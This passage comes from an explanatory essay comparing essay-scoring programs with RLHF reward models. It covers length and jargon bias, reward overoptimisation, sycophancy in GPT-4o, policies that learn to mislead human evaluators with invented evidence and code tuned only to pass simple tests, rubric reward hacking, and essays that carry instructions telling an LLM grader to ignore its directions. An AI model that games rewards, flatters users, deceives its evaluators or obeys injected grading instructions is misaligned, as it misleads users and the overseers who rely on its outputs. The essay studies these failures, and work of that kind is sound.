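These scores come from practice essays, and a candidate who submitted the same text in the real GRE would probably not get them. Cahill and colleagues explain that when e-rater's score is far from a human rater's in such exams, ETS sends the essay to expert raters and typically discards e-rater's score. BABEL therefore showed more about what e-rater measured than about how easily a candidate could cheat.

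The weakness also appeared in neural networks, which learn their own features from essays and scores instead of using hand-picked ones. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) tested two of these networks, and one BABEL essay received 22 points out of 30 from one and 18 from the other. One of the networks raised scores for common words and lowered them for some rare ones, so credit for obscure vocabulary can't fully explain its scores. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), almost all the models gave BABEL essays at least 60% of the available range.

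### ETS builds a detector, and its critics reply

Cahill and colleagues confirmed the problem on a larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on three of the tasks, but still much higher than the essays deserved.

They then trained a second program to tell BABEL essays from real ones, using the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. It classified all 41,260 essays in the test set correctly. The two groups' values on the measure of rare vocabulary did not overlap. E-rater's features were therefore enough to identify the nonsense, but its scoring formula only added up their values and could not account for the fact that real candidates never write with such a vocabulary.

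ETS also checked whether the detector would flag honest candidates. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, by the paper's detailed count. The paper's summary gives 76, which is the figure for only one task. Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or judged them unscorable.

Perelman published new tests of e-rater in 2020, partly in response to ETS's detector. According to Greene's summary, e-rater still gave high scores to nonsense, missed some glaring grammatical mistakes, and rewarded length and rare words. Greene adds that ETS had tried to catch the people exposing its failure instead of improving the scoring.

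Cahill and colleagues partly concede this, calling their detector a response to one kind of trick and saying that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of words in an essay. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive real ones. On the fifth, where candidates summarise and compare two sources, the groups overlapped considerably.

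The critics are right that detecting BABEL doesn't make e-rater better at judging an argument. But Perelman also claimed that students could learn to do what BABEL does. Computer-generated nonsense is weaker evidence for that claim, because no student is likely to produce 900 words of it from memory in an exam.

### Templates that candidates can memorise

Candidates can, however, memorise a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from the internet. It has more than 200 words and only four blanks, and includes sentences such as "There are a number of arguments in favour of my stance." A template can contain advanced vocabulary, varied sentences and many linking phrases, which are the features that scoring programs measure. Such a template is a longer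 version of the shell language that Bejar and colleagues found in GRE essays.

*A Few More e-rater Notes*, from the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, quotes ETS on why human and machine scores differed more for essays from mainland China. ETS suggested that coaching schools there made students memorise large chunks of text, which human raters might recognise as somewhat off topic and mark down.

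Raters need experience to recognise a template, though. Samant and colleagues, most of whom work for the testing company Pearson, say that raters often give a candidate the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template. They realise that they mislabelled the earlier essays only after seeing nearly identical wording several times. The same rater can therefore label two copies of a template differently, depending on when they see each one.

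In one labelling project, two readers judged whether each of 4,000 responses contained templated text. They agreed on 77.25% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.446. They disagreed partly about how much memorised text should count, since some candidates start from a template and add a lot of their own writing.

Pearson's detector compares each response with a list of known templates and with the wording of the question, then measures how much text is left over. The researchers trained it on 213 responses and tested it on 106. It found 32 of the 55 that a human had labelled as heavily templated and flagged none of the other 51, though with so few responses the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%. Some of the responses it missed used templates that weren't on the list.

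After Pearson began using the detector, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. Recent responses and social media showed that candidates were still using templates but had switched to new ones. Online advisers announced that "the algorithm had changed". Each new release of the detector caught more templates for a while, and then the rate fell again. Candidates and their advisers were searching for text that scored well, much as a policy does when a developer trains it against a reward model.

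The contest had one good effect, because candidates could beat the detector only by doing more of what the test was supposed to measure. Advisers increasingly told them that a template alone wouldn't earn a high score, and that they had to address the question and fill its gaps with more than single words.

### Language models as raters

A developer can give a language model the written rubric without first training it on thousands of human scores. This removes one way for a program to learn raters' biases, but the model can still have rater effects of its own.

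In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) had two certified human raters and ten language models score 120 texts by American students of Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 6, the two people's overall scores averaged 3.9 and 3.5. Eight of the models averaged between 3.2 and 3.6, OpenAI's o1 averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.0 averaged 2.5. Severity, measured in logits, ranged from −0.81 for the more lenient person to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0.

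The study found no clear centrality (overuse of the middle of the scale) in the models' overall scores. It found a slight sign of it in both human raters, whose scores varied less than the Rasch model predicted, but this is weak evidence because unusually consistent raters can produce the same pattern. Only 30 students wrote the texts, and one of the human raters had supplied the models' training examples. The published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), warns against using the results to rank models.

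The larger study in *LLM Judges as Raters* found much bigger differences in severity. Eleven models scored 1,400 essays from the Hewlett competition, and all were harsher on average than the trained raters on each of the four essay sets. The harshest and most lenient models were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, depending on the set, while the two human raters were about 1% apart. Even after allowing for the wider range expected from eleven raters than from two, the models' severities were about 8 to 15 times as spread out as the humans'.

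Other studies found less severity, or found leniency instead. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that a language model was as severe overall as a human expert. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used trial exams from Estonia, scored out of 27. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 9th-grade essays 1.1 points lower than people did, and 12th-grade essays 1.7 points higher. GPT-4.1 was 4.7 points too lenient on the 12th-grade essays, and a stricter prompt reduced this only to 4.3. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be as severe on one exam as on another.

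Severity can also change when a company updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded a set of 977 Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If one model scores every candidate, such a change works like a whole pool of raters drifting together, with no individual differences to offset it.

The same study measured halo as the correlation between scores for separate qualities after removing each essay's overall quality. When models and people scored the same essays, the models showed less halo. On one set of essays, the correlation was 0.19 for the median model and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On another, it was 0.37 for the median model and 0.53 and 0.59 for the people. An earlier comparison in the study had suggested that models were at least as bad as people, but the two groups had scored different exams. The paper treats the question as unresolved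 because these values depend heavily on the method of calculation.

The evidence on centrality was also mixed. On two of the four Hewlett sets, all eleven models scored weak essays higher and strong essays lower than the human raters did. This pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth.

### Do the old tricks still work?

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a program that uses GPT-5 models to look for relevant behaviour in short written answers, then combines the findings by regression. The test asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between teammates. The researchers altered 545 answers in several ways and scored them again:

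| Answer | Average words | Average score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| Original, repeated in full | 107 | 2.82 |
| Original, with the scenario restated | 96 | 3.12 |
| Original, with a sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Original, with a stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |
| Answer to another question about the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Answer to a question about a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

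Padding no longer helped, and repetition lowered the score. But Ravindran and Choi (2025) found that repeating an answer raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale in a program that used an earlier kind of neural network.

Adding the stock sentence still raised scores by 0.17 of a point. It also made scores less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. The gain may be partly deserved, since saying that one would be respectful is a relevant, if easy, answer. Answers to the wrong question lost much less when they concerned the right skill, so a memorised answer about teamwork might still earn some points on any teamwork question.

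Poor spelling hardly affected the program's scores until the researchers had changed more than 30% of the characters, whereas the trainee teachers in the halo experiments marked down arguments because of far fewer errors. But the program's designers had deliberately excluded writing quality from what it measured, and Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test. A language model that scores essays for writing skill could respond differently to both padding and spelling.

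Unlike e-rater, language models can also be fooled by instructions that a candidate writes into the essay, because they receive both the essay and the scoring instructions as text. Karjus and colleagues tested this on the Estonian exam. When the prompt had no protection against such instructions, inserting one raised scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, more than any bias they found in the models' ordinary scoring.

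*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reported better results with a model that graded answers using a rubric and a reference answer. In tests, the model rejected over 90% of each of three types of submission: empty answers such as "I don't know", requests to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct, and text that imitated the scoring format. But it sometimes gave partial credit to answers that contained praise for their own quality. Sometimes, when the answer was just the word "solution", the model filled in a correct justification from the reference answer and gave the candidate credit for it.

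## What a reward model learns from biased labels, and what optimisation adds

An essay-scoring program that gives too much credit for length gives some candidates better marks than they deserve. When a reward model has the same bias, the developer trains a chatbot to earn that credit, so every user gets longer answers.

A reward model can amplify annotators' bias towards a feature, and training can then turn a small difference in reward into a large change in the chatbot's behaviour. In the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a shift in annotators' choices from 50% to 53% raised one answer's reward by 0.12 relative to another's. The best policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12 / β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. A chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would then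 give the favoured one 77% of the time.

### Following length through training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured length at every stage. They trained reward models on three public datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against those reward models. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack infers preferences from upvotes on a technical question site. RLCD contains pairs of responses written by a language model, with one response in each pair intended to be better than the other.

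| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

WebGPT's labels favoured length the least, but its reward model followed length most closely and its policy's answers more than doubled in length. The size of the bias in the labels therefore poorly predicted the bias after training, at least in these three datasets. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had little room to grow.

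For the last column, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain, because few answers after training were as short as the original ones. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where answers averaged only 120 tokens, the share was 15%.

As with essay-scoring programs, part of the correlation between reward and length would arise even if the reward models gave length exactly the credit that the labels supported. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of people's choices, and the reward model matched only 61.5%. If preferences are roughly normally distributed, those rates correspond to correlations with preference of about 0.18 for length and 0.35 for the reward. Dividing 0.18 by 0.35, as for essay programs, gives an expected correlation of about 0.5 between length and reward. The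 other two datasets also give about 0.5, and the actual correlation was higher in all three, though only slightly for Stack.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length while keeping the KL penalty. Language model judges preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the reward model. On Stack and RLCD, the length-only policy did very slightly better than the reward-model policy.

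The judges may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers generated eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest, the selected answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The length-only policy won more often with shorter answers, which averaged 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description.

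### Reward models don't simply copy annotators

These results don't show whether a reward model gives length more weight than people do, because longer answers in ordinary data may also be better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

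OpenAI's GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions so that any general effect of rewriting applied to both. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature, and a majority vote determined the preferred answer. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

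On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure.

Much of the disagreement ran in one direction, which suggests it wasn't just noise. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and winning a comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

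The other two features, structure and sycophancy, followed different patterns. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who preferred it in about half the pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to see where the reward models' preferences might have come from. Annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. So they slightly favoured jargon, although the people who judged the rewritten pairs clearly disliked it.

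The two groups were different people, but there is also a simpler explanation. Jargon often accompanies expert knowledge in ordinary answers, so annotators may have been choosing answers for the knowledge. In the rewritten pairs, the jargon differed but the knowledge was the same. A reward model that had learned to reward jargon because it accompanied knowledge would still reward it in these pairs.

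Some of the 39.4% also reflects noise in the human judgements. The paper's agreement figures imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority, so another three people would often have reached a different verdict. But if noise were the only problem, people would have chosen the longer version about as often as the reward models did.

The rewriting wasn't perfect either. The paper's example of a wordier answer about exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day, so it contains more information as well as more words. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves and knew what they were testing, so the evidence that reward models overvalue a feature is stronger for length and jargon than for vagueness.

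### How a reward model can learn a bias that nobody had

A reward model can favour long answers even if every annotator ignores length. Suppose annotators care only about substance, and substance and length have a correlation of 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model can measure length exactly, but its reading of substance is half signal and half noise. The best linear prediction of what annotators will value is then

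reward = 0.43 × (noisy reading of substance) + 0.29 × length

As in the essay studies with imperfect measures of ability, length gets a weight because it makes up for what the reward model's noisy measure of substance misses. If the model measured substance perfectly, it would give length no weight. With the noisy measure, padding an answer by one standard deviation of length without adding substance raises its reward by 0.29, while the annotators would give no credit for the padding.

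Singhal and colleagues found signs of such a shortcut when they tracked individual pairs of answers through training. Their reward models had low confidence on most pairs. People had preferred the longer answer in most of the pairs that the models predicted confidently and correctly, and the shorter answer in most of those that the models got confidently wrong.

By the same reasoning, a reward model could underestimate a human bias that is hard to detect. Detecting sycophancy requires inferring what the user believes and comparing it with the answer, which is harder than detecting length. That might be why the reward models were no more sycophantic than people, but nobody has tested this explanation.

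### What optimisation adds to a small bonus

Earlier we saw that the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). This formula shows how much longer answers become when the reward model gives a bonus of b for each word.

Suppose that the reference model's answers have lengths L that are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and that length is independent of the rest of the reward. Multiplying the normal distribution by exp(bL / β) gives

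exp( −(L − m)² / 2s² ) · exp( bL / β ) ∝ exp( −(L − m − bs²/β)² / 2s² )

The right-hand side is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Its mean is higher by

bs² / β

If s is 50 words, b is 0.002 and β is 0.1, the average answer grows by 0.002 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 50 words. The bonus looks harmless in the labels. An answer 50 words longer than an equally good one gets an extra 0.1 of reward, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that it will win 52.5% of comparisons. The effect on the policy is much larger:

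| β | Average increase in length | Chance that the trained policy's answer is longer than the reference model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 words | 64% |
| 0.1 | 50 words | 76% |
| 0.05 | 100 words | 92% |

Halving β doubles the increase. The spread of lengths has a larger effect because the formula squares it. If the standard deviation of the reference model's answer lengths doubled to 100 words, the same bonus at β = 0.1 would add 200 words.

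*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The doubling doesn't change which of two answers has the higher reward. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically, and so get the same score on any ranking test, yet produce policies that write answers of very different lengths.

Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. Answers can't have negative length and usually have a maximum. A reward model's bonus for length may shrink as answers get longer, and training may stop well before it reaches the best policy. The formula shows how a bias can grow, but we can't use it to predict how long a particular chatbot's answers will be.

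### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

Length could grow like this without making answers much worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, investigated when optimisation does real harm. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they replaced the annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them.

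They then optimised policies against the smaller models, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. As optimisation continued, the true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the true score well:

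best-of-n: d (a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − c·log d)

Here a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting value at d = a/c. Larger reward models and more data slowed the decline. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the policy's true score at a given distance, although the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

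Random error in the reward can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the reward is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. When optimisation raises the reward by one point, the true score rises by half a point on average, so noise slows the improvement but never makes answers worse. For the true score to fall, the reward model has to be systematically wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

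The experiment leaves out annotator bias because the large reward model's scores were correct by definition. If that model had rewarded padding, padding would have raised the "true" score. With human labels, quality could start to fall while even fresh human ratings were still rising.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this method also leads to over-optimisation, and that smaller models depend more on simple features such as length. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) related over-optimisation to the amount of preference data, using newer reward models and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

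### Agreement with the user

Users may also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots tested. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether annotators had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential features, but truthfulness also helped.

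Optimising against the reward model behind Claude 2 made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common. When researchers gave that reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, it selected more truthful answers. It could therefore evidently identify many truthful answers that it didn't otherwise select.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases agreement and when it reduces it. Their result implies that, for prompts where the user is wrong,

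new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

With weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if the reference model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its correcting answers. With strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the averages. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.3, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0.2 and one in ten is so charming that it gets 0.6. The agreeing answers average only 0.24, so a developer who compared average rewards would expect agreement to fall. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, the trained policy agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 but 50% at β = 0.1.

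The result also depends on the reference model. If that model agreed with the user only 1% of the time, the same rewards at β = 0.1 would raise the rate to just over 2%.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. With best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with n on those prompts and decreased on the rest. It is unknown how common each kind of prompt is in ordinary use, since the researchers wrote a mistake into every prompt.

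Preference data may not be the only source of the problem. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this comparison alone doesn't show that annotators' choices caused the difference.

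Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels will favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt chooses between the answers, because that person shares any misconception in it. They haven't tested this, but ratings from a chatbot's users are labels of this kind, and OpenAI was using them during its best-known problem with sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

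OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

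In its own early assessment, the company says only that the thumbs-up ratings likely contributed, and gives no figures for how much. But it describes a failure that is possible under the formulas, in which a modest preference among users became obvious behaviour within one update, and a test of what users liked couldn't detect it.

### When training makes raters less accurate

A policy can also learn to write answers whose mistakes people are less likely to notice, so we can't always treat annotators' errors as fixed while the policy changes, as we have so far. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading comprehension and programming, where they could check the answers independently.

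People judged answers that two models with 7 billion parameters gave before and after reinforcement learning. For reading comprehension, 35 people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew which version of the model had written an answer.

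| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers people approved | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

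The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The reading model now defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. In one of the two reading experiments, people made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

The programming reward came from tests rather than preference data. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The policy learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. Its code also became less readable and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

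The time limits probably made these effects larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. The models were also small by the standards of 2026. A stronger model might give more correct answers, but its remaining errors could be harder to find.

The answers had changed, so these evaluators could have approved more of them without lowering their standard. They would still seem more lenient to a supervisor who saw only the approval rates. Having them rate some of the old answers again, as testing programmes do with old essays, would help to distinguish a change in standard from a change in the answers, but it wouldn't make the new labels more accurate.

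### How far the comparison with essay scoring holds

Essay-scoring programs and reward models both predict people's judgements less well once the writer is trying to earn a high score. The nonsense essays from BABEL are a crude example, and the falling true scores in the experiments by Gao and colleagues are a more gradual one.

Optimising a policy involves trying far more answers than a student could. A student might practise a few essays and learn one or two scores. Gao and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of three attempts averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 60,000 averages about 4.3. Reinforcement learning goes further, since each score changes how the policy writes its next answers. Both methods can exploit the reward model's errors without anyone identifying them, whereas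 a student has to discover the trick or hear about it from a coach.

However, students have no KL penalty. A penalty for unlikely text would have been very large for BABEL's rare words, but it is much smaller for changes that look ordinary. In the length example, adding 50 words to the average answer increases the KL penalty by 0.05 and the reward by 0.1. A policy is therefore more likely to become wordy or agreeable than to write gibberish.

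Developers can also retrain the reward model on comparisons between the policy's latest answers. Pearson did something similar when it updated its detector for memorised essays, and each release worked for a while. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Covering a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final true score by

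c · d · log k

This assumes that a and c stay the same in every round, which they didn't test.

Retraining the reward model on new labels works if annotators reject what the policy has learned to exploit. Suppose the reward model overvalues jargon and the policy starts to fill its answers with it. Annotators who dislike jargon will choose the plainer answers, and the next reward model can learn from those choices. But if the annotators like jargon, their new labels will reward it again. If the policy has learned to make its mistakes harder to spot, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the new labels may be worse than the old ones.

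When a program scores important exams, human raters also score them to catch the program's large errors. But during reinforcement learning, nobody reads most of the answers that the reward model scores. People see the result only when the developer tests the finished model, and the users who tried GPT-4o in testing rated it well.

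## Corrections, and how they can move the bias elsewhere

A developer can try to correct a bias by training and checking raters, by changing the kind of judgement they make, or by adjusting the reward model trained on their labels. Training and checks can reduce many rater errors, but people can't simply stop liking polished prose. A reward model is easier to change, but the effect on the policy is harder to predict.

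### Training and checking the raters

| Remedy | Errors it can reduce or reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration texts with expert scores | Differences in severity, drift of the whole pool, overuse of the middle | Any bias the experts share |
| Hidden repeats to the same rater | Random error, drift in one person | A constant bias of any size |
| Double scoring | Random error, one person's severity | A bias both raters share |
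| Rotating raters between teams | Standards peculiar to one team | A bias of the whole pool |
| Feedback on each rater's errors | Errors that the reference scores expose | Errors in the reference scores |

Testing programmes have used most of these remedies for decades, but the evidence that they work is mostly indirect, because few programmes leave some raters untrained or unchecked for comparison. The Golden State Examination study attempted this comparison for feedback but failed. Palermo's closely monitored raters were much steadier than the classroom observers, but scoring a lesson is a different task from scoring a short text. The best evidence is for shorter shifts and sessions, which were associated with greater accuracy among raters of spoken English.

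Simply warning raters about a bias may do little, judging by the 1966 experiment on language errors and the later ones with blue dots.

Calibration could do more to catch a particular bias if developers chose the texts to test for it. Suppose annotators must get 75% of 20 calibration pairs right, and the better answer is the more polished one in 16 of them. Someone who always picks the more polished answer scores 80% and passes. If the better answer is more polished in only ten pairs, that person scores 50% and fails.

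Double scoring can make a shared bias look stronger in preference data. Suppose each annotator has a 57% chance of choosing the longer of two equally good answers. If the developer keeps only the majority choice of three annotators, the longer answer wins 60% of the time, and with five annotators it wins 63%. Majority voting similarly exaggerates small differences in quality, so the ranking of answers hardly changes. But the reward model learns larger gaps between answers, which change the policy more unless the developer also raises β. Training on every individual label avoids inflating these gaps.

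Rotating raters across models matters most when they rate single answers, because a rater's severity cancels out when the same person compares two answers. Rotation can still help with comparisons if one team has its own taste, because it prevents any model's answers from going only to that team.

### Does splitting the judgement reduce halo?

An analytic rubric alone seems to do little to reduce halo. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers found signs of illusory halo when the same person gave several scores, and Rezaei and Lovorn's untrained raters still favoured the polished essay when they used a rubric.

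Adding up the separate scores doesn't remove the halo either, because each of them can contain the same undeserved credit for good prose.

Giving each criterion to a different rater stops one rating from influencing the next, but a rater who judges only the argument still reads the prose and can be influenced by it. A narrower question can help more. "Does the answer say that 1900 was not a leap year?" leaves less room for a general impression than "How accurate is the answer?"

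### Rubrics as rewards for language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used such narrow questions to train language models. They write a list of criteria for each prompt, and a second language model judges which of them an answer meets. If gₖ is 1 when the judge credits criterion k and 0 when it doesn't, and wₖ is the criterion's weight, the usual reward is

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

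when all the weights are positive. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what a policy learns from this reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers, but took no part in training.

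Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of those criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

Part of the rise could happen without more exploitation, because wrong credits make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements run out. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

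The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, about equally often. If a criterion requires an answer to say that century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400, a judge might credit an answer that states only half of the rule, one that seems to imply the rule but never states it, or one that vaguely remarks that some years are special. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, split among the three kinds in nearly the same proportions.

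*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related failure, "Vacuous Credit", in which a judge gives a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing.

A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained using the stronger judge. With the rubric, judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

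In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether statements were true or on leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The policy's answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

The researchers trained each policy only once and did not vary the balance of the rubrics, so they can't show that this balance caused the decline. Another limitation is that all the judges were language models. Such models often favour long answers, though, so their preference for the original model's shorter ones is harder to dismiss.

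*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. This should make single criteria harder to exploit, but if most of a rubric's criteria reward inclusion, the ones left after removal usually will too.

*Rubric Dropout* detects exploitation by checking whether the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's grows. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow, because it would shift that judge's scores by a constant. That is true of how severe or lenient a judge is, but not of length bias. A judge that gives the same extra credit for each word will overrate the policy's answers more as they get longer. If both judges give this credit, the gap can stay small even as the policy pads its answers.

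Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting a known bias in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training environment with such a judge, which lets researchers see when a policy begins to exploit the bias.

### Adding training pairs that break the link

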